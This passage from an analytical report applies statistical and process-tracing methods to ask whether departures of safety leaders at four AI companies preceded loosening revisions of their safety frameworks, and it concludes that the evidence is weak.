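The source for Sandhini Agarwal's exit, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), gives only the month. Agarwal's one-year term as chair of the SAG was due to end in about February 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a new chair, so the table may be missing a change of chair.

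Heidecke's exit may also have come slightly before its listed date, because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* says he told staff "last week". A few days' difference would not change the order of events.

### What the dates show at each company

Eight of OpenAI's twelve changes came between the beta and version 2. The Superalignment exits were much closer to the beta than to version 2, so pairing each departure with the nearest version would match them with a framework that came before them. Schulman's exit could be paired with either version, since he left sometime before 26 August 2024 and the halfway point between the two was 16 August. None of the 2026 changes has a revision near it so far.

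Anthropic published eight revisions but had only three listed leadership changes. Mrinank Sharma's resignation came 15 days before version 3.0, 52 days before 3.1 and 79 days before 3.2, so one departure falls in the 90 days before three revisions. The other five revisions had no listed change in the 90 days before them, though Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer on the day version 2.0 took effect. These gaps run to the dates the versions took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits Anthropic to publishing each version on or before that date, so the gap to publication could be a little shorter.

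Google DeepMind's three revisions all came at least 349 days after Anca Dragan's appointment, the only leadership change listed for the company. Meta's director was in post by the date printed on version 2.0, but the start date is unknown, so the gap cannot be calculated.

Every revision in the last column of the table is mixed, so the column can't show whether companies loosen their rules more often after losing a safety leader. The two revisions with a clear direction don't fit that idea. Anthropic's version 2.2, which only loosened the policy, came 211 days after the change of officer. Version 3.2, which only tightened it, came 79 days after Sharma resigned.

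### A simple chance calculation

Suppose a company has *k* leadership changes, which fall at random over *T* days. Each change has a probability of *w*/*T* of landing in the *w* days before a particular revision, so on average *kw*/*T* changes will land there. The probability that at least one does is approximately

1 − exp(−*kw*/*T*)

where exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*.

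With ten changes in 1,130 days and a 90-day window, *kw*/*T* is about 0.80 and the probability is about 55%. With two changes, the probability is about 15%. Widening the window to 180 days raises the probability for ten changes to about 80%.

The next table repeats the calculation with the actual counts. OpenAI has three rows because the answer depends on what counts as a leadership change.

| Company and counting rule | Changes | At least one in 90 days | At least one in 180 days |
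|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main list | 12 | 62% | 85% |
| OpenAI, without appointments | 9 | 51% | 76% |
| OpenAI, with borderline cases | 16 | 72% | 92% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 21% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 8% | 15% |
| Meta | 1 | 8% | 15% |

The borderline cases are David Robinson's exit, Joshua Achiam's appointment to lead Mission Alignment, the closure of that team, and Zico Kolter's appointment as chair of the board's safety committee. OpenAI's framework did not yet mention that committee when Kolter was appointed.

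A single safety leadership change in the 90 days before version 2 of OpenAI's framework would therefore be unremarkable. There were two, Agarwal's appointment and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move, and at least two would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

The result is more surprising with a 180-day window, which contains five of the twelve changes. The probability of five or more by chance is only about 3%. But one of the five is Heidecke's appointment, which happened because Lilian Weng left. If those two count as one change, the window contains four of eleven, and the probability rises to 8%. Without any appointments, it contains three of nine, and the probability is 16%. OpenAI's safety leadership changed a lot that winter, but how unusual this looks depends heavily on which changes we count and how we group them.

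The formula covers one revision at a time, which is misleading for Anthropic because it has made eight. The 90-day periods before those revisions overlap, but together they cover 448 days, or about 40% of the total. If three changes fell at random, the chance that at least one landed in those periods would be 78%, or 41% counting only the two major versions, 2.0 and 3.0. A company that revises its policy often will tend to have departures shortly before revisions, even if nobody leaves because of them.

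### Clusters, windows and counting rules

The formula assumes that each change is independent of the others, but safety leaders often leave in groups. Three of OpenAI's twelve changes came in July 2026, and Axios described a "spate of departures" from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. One resignation can prompt others, and an outside pressure can affect several people at once. Because clustered changes fall within short periods, two or three are more likely to occur near a revision by chance than the formula suggests.

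The result also depends on the length of the window. Brundage announced his exit 174 days before version 2, so shortening the window from 180 to 170 days excludes it and raises the probability of the observed result occurring by chance from about 3% to about 9%. Someone who tries several windows and reports the most impressive one will often find a pattern in random dates.

It would be better to choose the window before OpenAI publishes its next framework. A 90-day window would already exclude all the listed changes of July 2026, because the framework would have had to appear by 29 October for the last of them to count. Those changes include the merger of safety and research, the one people most want to connect with the promised rewrite. A 180-day window would include the merger only if OpenAI published by 6 January 2027.

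The start and end of the period are also somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team by 26 October 2023, six days before the period begins and 53 days before the beta framework. Starting the period a week earlier would add this announcement as another change shortly before a framework appeared.

A looser seniority rule that counted general executives would similarly raise the number of changes at Google DeepMind, making it more likely that one falls near a revision by chance. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the lab's restructuring to model delays and "a string of high-profile exits".

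### Comparing the days before and after

A better check is to compare the number of leadership changes before a revision with the number in an equal period after it. Changes should be about as common before as after if busy periods at the company produce both kinds of event, but more common before if departures make revisions possible. This check doesn't require an estimate of how often changes happen over the whole three years.

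The table counts each leadership change once, paired with the nearest revision. It leaves out first publications. It also leaves out Kaplan's appointment because that came on the same day as version 2.0.

| Revisions | 90 days before | 90 days after | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic, eight revisions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, three revisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
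| Meta, version 2.0 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

With the longer window, seven changes came before a revision and none came after. If each were an independent coin toss, all seven would come before a revision only once in 128 times. This is the best statistical evidence for a pattern in these dates, but it is weaker than it looks because five of the seven changes came before the same revision at one company. Those five include both Weng's exit and the appointment of Weng's successor. One of the other two is Jan Leike's arrival at Anthropic, which can't have weakened the company's rules by removing a safety leader.

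If each revision counts as one observation, three had leadership changes nearby: OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0. All three had more leadership changes before the revision than after it, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Including first publications would add a case in the other direction, because the Superalignment exits came within 180 days after OpenAI's beta.

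The comparison also counts a resignation over a draft as "before", so dates of drafts would help more here than a larger sample.

### Shuffling the dates

Researchers in other fields have a more general method for this problem, called event coincidence analysis. Donges and colleagues developed it to study pairs of event series, and used it to find evidence that floods trigger epidemics (*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, 2015).

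A researcher first counts how often an event of one kind follows an event of the other kind within a chosen window, then compares that count with what random dates would produce. The random dates can be completely independent, as in the formula above, or can keep the typical spacing between events, which is more realistic when events cluster.

OpenAI has one revision in the table, and it had a leadership change in the 90 days before it, so 100% of its revisions followed a change. But only two of the twelve changes, or 17%, came in the 90 days before a revision. Quoting only the first percentage would make the link between changes and revisions seem much closer.

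The method can also include a delay between the two events, which suits policies that take months to write. OpenAI was working on version 2 at least 67 days before publication. With a delay of 67 days, the 90-day window runs from 9 November 2024 to 7 February 2025. It misses Weng's announcement by one day but includes her last day at work.

OpenAI's dates allow a simple version of the test that keeps its clusters intact. Leave the twelve changes where they are, and imagine version 2 coming out on each day of the period in turn:

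- On about 54% of days, at least one change falls in the previous 90 days. The formula gave 62%.
- On about 30% of days, at least two do, compared with 25% when changes fall independently.
- On between 3% and 10% of days, at least five changes fall in the previous 180 days. The range comes from changes without an exact date.

The clusters therefore make the five changes before version 2 somewhat less surprising, though still unusual. This test still counts Weng's exit and Heidecke's appointment separately and uses a 180-day window chosen after the dates were known.

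Donges and colleagues also describe how to combine several pairs of series, so each company's leadership changes could be compared with its own revisions and the results added together. This would be better than mixing all the dates, which might pair an exit at OpenAI with a revision at Meta. The combined data would still include only 17 leadership changes, one without a usable date, and 13 revisions.

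*CoinCalc* (2016) presents an R package that can do the calculation, and notes that the method uses only the timing of events. The method would therefore give Anthropic's amendment of one footnote in version 2.2 the same weight as its complete rewrite in version 3.0. It also wouldn't take into account that Candela had helped prepare OpenAI's version 2 or that Kaplan had to propose changes to Anthropic's policy.

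### Why four companies in the same order would not be enough

A sign test is even simpler because it uses only the order of the two events, not the length of the gap between them. If leadership changes and revisions are unrelated, the leadership change should come first at about half of the companies.

The probability that the departure would come first at all four companies by chance is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. This one-sided figure counts only the order that the researcher predicted. If the revision coming first at all four would have seemed just as interesting, the probability doubles to 12.5%. Researchers often use 5% as the limit for calling a result statistically significant, so even four out of four would not be significant.

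The actual dates don't show a leadership change before a revision at every company. At OpenAI, the nearest change came before version 2. At Anthropic, the order depends on which revision is counted, since Sharma left before version 3.0 but Kaplan took over on the same day as version 2.0. Google DeepMind's only listed change came before its framework was first published, which isn't a revision, and Meta's listed change has no start date. That leaves one or two companies where the change came first, and the probability of that order occurring by chance is 1 in 2 for one company and 1 in 4 for two.

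The test also assumes that the companies are independent, although the same summit and laws affected several of them. A fifth independent company with the same order would lower the one-sided probability to 1 in 32, or about 3%. Other developers have published frameworks, so a larger comparison is possible, but it would need reliable dates for changes in their safety leadership.

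## Can so few cases show that one change led to the other?

Data from more companies would help to rule out coincidence, but it wouldn't show that departures lead to revisions. Even if safety leaders left shortly before revisions at twenty companies, competition could have caused both. To test whether one leads to the other, researchers can compare the companies' circumstances or look for evidence inside a single company. With only four companies to compare, evidence from inside one of them is more useful than a comparison.

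### What a comparison of four companies assumes

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find a cause by comparing cases. In the method of agreement, a researcher compares cases with the same outcome and looks for a circumstance they all share. In the method of difference, the researcher compares cases with different outcomes that are alike in every respect but one, and treats that difference as the cause.

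The method of agreement suits the promises to pause, because the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned them. Anthropic apparently kept the same Responsible Scaling Officer when it did so, and no safety leader is known to have left Google DeepMind or Meta shortly before their revisions. The method therefore rules out the loss of a safety leader as the cause, but it can't show which shared circumstance, such as competition or more capable models, was responsible.

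Taken literally, the method of difference implies that losing safety leaders helps a company keep its rule for stopping development, which few people would believe. OpenAI had much more turnover among safety leaders than Anthropic, yet version 2 of its framework still requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no general promise to stop.

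In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1991) argued that studies of so few cases need four assumptions that rarely fit real social processes, and none of them is safe to make about these four companies.

| Assumption | Problem in comparing OpenAI with Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A cause always produces its effect | A departure might only make a looser framework more likely |
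| The researcher has classified every case correctly | If Anthropic had changed its officer without telling the public, it would belong with the companies that had turnover |
| There is only one cause | OpenAI and Anthropic may have loosened their rules for different reasons |
| Causes don't affect one another | Losing a safety leader may matter only if that person disagreed with the chief executive |

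Relying on the first assumption can lead to wrong conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that losing a safety leader raises the chance of a looser framework from 30% to 60%, and we compare a company that lost its leader with one that didn't. Mill's method detects the effect only if the company that lost its leader loosens its framework and the other doesn't, which happens 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). Both companies do the same thing 46% of the time, and in the remaining 12%, only the company that kept its leader loosens its framework. The comparison is therefore more likely to miss or reverse this large effect than to detect it.

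Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* also criticizes Mill's methods for ignoring probability. The useful comparison is between how often companies loosen their rules after losing a safety leader and how often they do so otherwise. Four companies are too few to estimate either rate.

Having only four companies also sets a limit that better measurement can't remove. A yes-or-no feature can have only 16 different patterns across four companies, so among any 17 such features, at least two must have the same pattern. If the same companies had new safety leaders and new investors, comparing the four couldn't show which of the two mattered.

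### Four tests for evidence inside one company

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, values comparisons of matched cases but thinks they urgently need evidence from within each case. Process tracing provides that evidence. A researcher lists the rival explanations for an event, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it.

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests that differ in how much a researcher learns from finding a piece of evidence or failing to find it. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* sets them out in an appendix.

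| Test | If the evidence is there | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | It survives, but isn't confirmed | It is eliminated |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It is somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are eliminated | It is eliminated |

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move from OpenAI's Preparedness team, about 22 days before version 2 of the framework, is weak evidence of a link. His absence could have made it easier to loosen the framework, but the timing would also be unsurprising if the two events were unrelated.

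The claim that the same move prompted OpenAI to revise the framework fails a hoop test, because the revision was under way before he moved. This doesn't rule out the weaker claim that his absence affected the final text.

The sign-off rules in Meta's framework rely on a post that Meta created in its 2025 reorganization. The reorganization therefore almost certainly shaped those rules, but this does not show that it led Meta to drop its "Stop" rule.

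No public evidence about any of the four companies is doubly decisive. Evidence that strong would be something like a complete set of OpenAI's drafts and minutes showing that the company removed the rival-release clause because Candela objected and restored it because he had left. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, but that researchers can sometimes get a similar result by combining weaker ones. In the Sherlock Holmes story he uses as an example, hoop tests eliminate two human suspects in a killing, leaving the racehorse as the remaining suspect.

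Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete and only one of them is the actual cause. Collier warns in a 2019 addendum to the article that explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Competition could have made OpenAI want a looser framework, while departures could have made one easier to adopt.

It can also be unclear which test applies. An OpenAI spokesperson said, for example, that Candela was closely involved in preparing version 2. If this means that he supported the looser clauses, the idea that his departure removed an obstacle fails a hoop test. If it means only that he worked on the document, the remark is a straw in the wind.

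### Weighing evidence by degree

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four labels, because evidence can have any strength and doesn't come in four kinds. They prefer to ask how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. For two rival explanations, A and B, Bayes' rule then gives

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before it × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

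The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a piece of evidence has a probability of 0.6 if commercial pressure explains version 2 and 0.3 if turnover made it possible. The ratio is 2, so someone who began with even odds should favor commercial pressure by 2 to 1. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against commercial pressure should move to 2 to 1 against it.

How strongly evidence favors one explanation over another depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each, so evidence that is quite unlikely under both can still be useful. Evidence that fits one explanation perfectly is worthless if it fits the rival equally well. Commentators on safety departures often overlook this, showing that the dates fit one explanation without checking how well they fit the others.

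The rival explanation has to be specific, because "turnover didn't matter" covers so many possibilities that nobody can say how likely any given evidence would be if it were true. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, Fairfield and Charman (2018) suggest giving all the explanations equal probability when a researcher has no good reason to prefer one at the start. They also discuss reporting the likelihood ratios instead and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

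### A worked case: OpenAI's version 2

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework suits this method because outsiders know a fair amount about the months before it. There are four main explanations of how its looser clauses relate to the leadership changes that winter:

- **Enabling turnover:** safety leaders left for other reasons, and without them OpenAI found it easier to loosen the framework.
- **Planned changes:** OpenAI meant to loosen the framework, and safety leaders left because they knew or suspected this.
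- **Commercial pressure:** competition and the need for faster releases led both to the looser clauses and to the departures.
- **Unrelated:** people left or moved for their own reasons, and OpenAI revised the framework for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

More than one of these explanations could be partly true, so the probability given for each is the chance that it is the *main* explanation. Each starts at 25%.

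#### What each piece of evidence is worth

The footnotes to version 2 help to date the text. In them, OpenAI credits Meta's February 2025 framework for its criteria and writes that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, probably version 2.0 of October 2024. Miles Brundage announced his exit from OpenAI eight days after that policy took effect, and Lilian Weng had left by mid-November. Neither is likely to have seen these passages in their final form, which counts against the explanation that they left because of planned changes to the framework. Candela, the leader closest to the framework, could have seen them, because he was still in his post while OpenAI wrote some of the most important parts. This counts against the explanation that turnover enabled the revision.

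The people who left didn't publicly blame a draft framework revision. Brundage wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and Candela wrote cheerfully about returning to hands-on work. If planned changes had driven them out, we might expect at least one of them to have said so, especially as OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements had become a public embarrassment months earlier. Their silence isn't conclusive, because people who hope to keep working in a small industry have other reasons to be discreet.

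There are several signs of commercial pressure. OpenAI added a clause about rivals' releases and cited its own faster pace of releases as a reason for changing its tests. Obsolete and The Decoder linked the new framework to reports that the company had cut the time spent on safety testing. These two articles should count as one piece of evidence, since they probably rest on the same Financial Times story. Fairfield and Charman give the general rule that the probability of each new piece of evidence must take account of the evidence already counted.

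Version 2 also tightened some rules, for example by covering certain agents used only inside OpenAI. This fits best with the explanation that the company was mostly updating its methods, since the other three explanations would mainly lead to looser rules.

The number of leadership changes before version 2 is evidence against the view that they were unrelated to the revision. Five happened in the preceding 180 days. If they were unrelated, the chance of so many was between 3% and 16%, depending on how one counts them.

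The spokesperson's remark about Candela's close involvement adds almost nothing. OpenAI would have wanted to say this whether he left happily or in protest.

The table expresses these judgments as probabilities. **All the numbers are invented to show the method**, although the 0.1 in the row on leadership changes is based on the chance calculation.

| Evidence | Enabling turnover | Planned changes | Commercial pressure | Unrelated |
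|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wrote parts of the text after Brundage and Weng left but before Candela moved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody who left publicly blamed a draft | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rival-release clause, faster releases and reports of shorter tests | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Version 2 both tightened and loosened the rules | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Five leadership changes in 180 days | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
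| The spokesperson's remark | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after all the evidence** | **24%** | **5%** | **51%** | **20%** |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the numbers above it, divided by the sum of the products for all four columns. The starting probabilities and the numbers for the spokesperson's remark cancel out because they are the same in every column.

#### How firm is the answer?

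The evidence favors commercial pressure over enabling turnover by about 2.1 to 1. Fairfield and Charman measure such ratios in decibels, where 10 to 1 is 10 decibels and 100 to 1 is 20. A ratio of 2.1 to 1 is about 3 decibels, which in sound is roughly the smallest change in loudness a person can notice. They suggest 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for evidence that decisively favors one explanation. The only sizable result is the 10 to 1 against planned changes, and it depends heavily on how one interprets people's silence.

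Small changes to the table alter the ranking. For example, a reader who distrusts the count of leadership changes could leave out that row. The explanation that leadership changes and framework revisions are unrelated would then rank first at 43%, ahead of commercial pressure at 37%.

The row on commercial pressure matters just as much. A supporter of the enabling turnover explanation could reply that competition was always there, and that a rival-release clause is what one would expect once nobody senior was left to argue against it. If the 0.3 for enabling turnover becomes 0.6, the two explanations are almost equal. This is a disagreement about how companies work, and the table at least shows where it lies. Fairfield and Charman consider locating such disagreements one of the method's main uses.

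The figure for commercial pressure is probably too high in any case, because that explanation requires the pressure to have affected both the framework and the staff. There is decent evidence that it affected the framework, but very little that it affected the departures, and Candela's account of wanting to write code again is evidence against it.

The list of explanations may also be incomplete. OpenAI's reorganization of its safety work could have led to both Candela's move and parts of the new text. Adding this explanation would mean recalculating the probabilities. If it fitted the evidence as well as commercial pressure does, the two explanations would each have a probability of 34%.

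It is fair to ask what the numbers add if someone has to invent them. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) reports the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's reply that researchers have to make these judgments anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them visible. That reply is good as long as nobody presents the 51% as a finding.

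### Which records would settle more?

The public evidence is weak mainly because it comes from outside the drafting process. Records from inside it could be far more informative.

| Record | What it could reveal | Is it public for version 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | Whether each looser clause appeared before or after a departure | No |
| Comments by people who left | Whether they objected to a clause, and what happened to the objection | Their public statements are, but no comments on drafts |
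| Approval records | Who supported the changes, and for what reasons | No |
| Court testimony | What executives say under oath about how they made decisions | Some exists, but none seems to cover version 2 |
| Legal justifications for changes | The company's official reasons | No, because the law came later |

Dated drafts would probably be the most useful evidence. Suppose they showed that the rival-release clause first appeared in April 2025, after Candela had moved. With invented numbers again, that timing might have a probability of 0.5 under enabling turnover but only 0.1 under commercial pressure, which had been building for months. The likelihood ratio of 5 would outweigh all the evidence in the table, turning odds of 2.1 to 1 for commercial pressure into 2.3 to 1 for enabling turnover.

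Approval records for version 2 very likely exist, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had to review the changes. OpenAI also promised in version 2 to document the group's decisions and reasoning. It lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but doesn't promise one for changes to the framework. Outsiders can't request any summaries.

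#### What the courts have produced

The best chance so far to see how OpenAI works internally was Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused Sam Altman of betraying a promise to keep the company a nonprofit. Safety came up repeatedly, but the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*). The lawyers therefore had little reason to ask who wrote which clause of a safety framework. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

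Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This is one executive's account of a conversation with another, and it concerns a model release, not a framework revision. But if people sometimes bypassed the safety board, formal records such as its minutes might leave out important decisions.

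Murati announced her departure in September 2024, nearly seven months before version 2, so she may have known little about the drafting. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make more documents public if the state asks for drafts and the court releases them.

#### What the law requires companies to explain

The duty to justify material changes under California's SB 53 took effect too late to apply to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It may not apply to the next version either, because OpenAI could argue that the duty covers only the Frontier Governance Framework, its separate document for complying with the law.

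A justification would be weak evidence even if OpenAI published one. A company that had loosened its rules because the main opponent had left would not say so. It would probably cite better methods or a changing market, as it would under any of the other explanations. Published reasons are most useful when they include something outsiders can check, such as the date work on the revision began.

### Can insiders' accounts be trusted?

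Most of these records would come from people with a stake in the story, such as those who resigned and may want to look principled, or those who stayed and may want to defend the company. Many insiders also know less than outsiders assume. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were kept in separate groups and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

To account for bias, Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a particular person *said* something as the evidence. The researcher then asks how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. In their example, a president's close adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had persuaded the public. The adviser might well say the same thing if the real reason was bribery, so the statement does little to rule bribery out.

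The same reasoning makes some biased accounts valuable. David Robinson's remark that OpenAI was changing quickly is better evidence of change than a similar remark from a spokesperson, because he was also a critic of the company. For version 2, the strongest testimony would come from a current executive who admitted that a departure had made a clause easier to pass, or from a former safety leader who said that it had made no difference.

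Knowing a witness's motives doesn't help if the witness has no first-hand knowledge of what happened. Five former employees who all heard the same rumor are closer to one witness than to five, and a researcher who multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent will be far too confident. One former employee's account of a particular meeting, with a date that someone else can check, is stronger evidence than a dozen former employees' agreement about the general mood.
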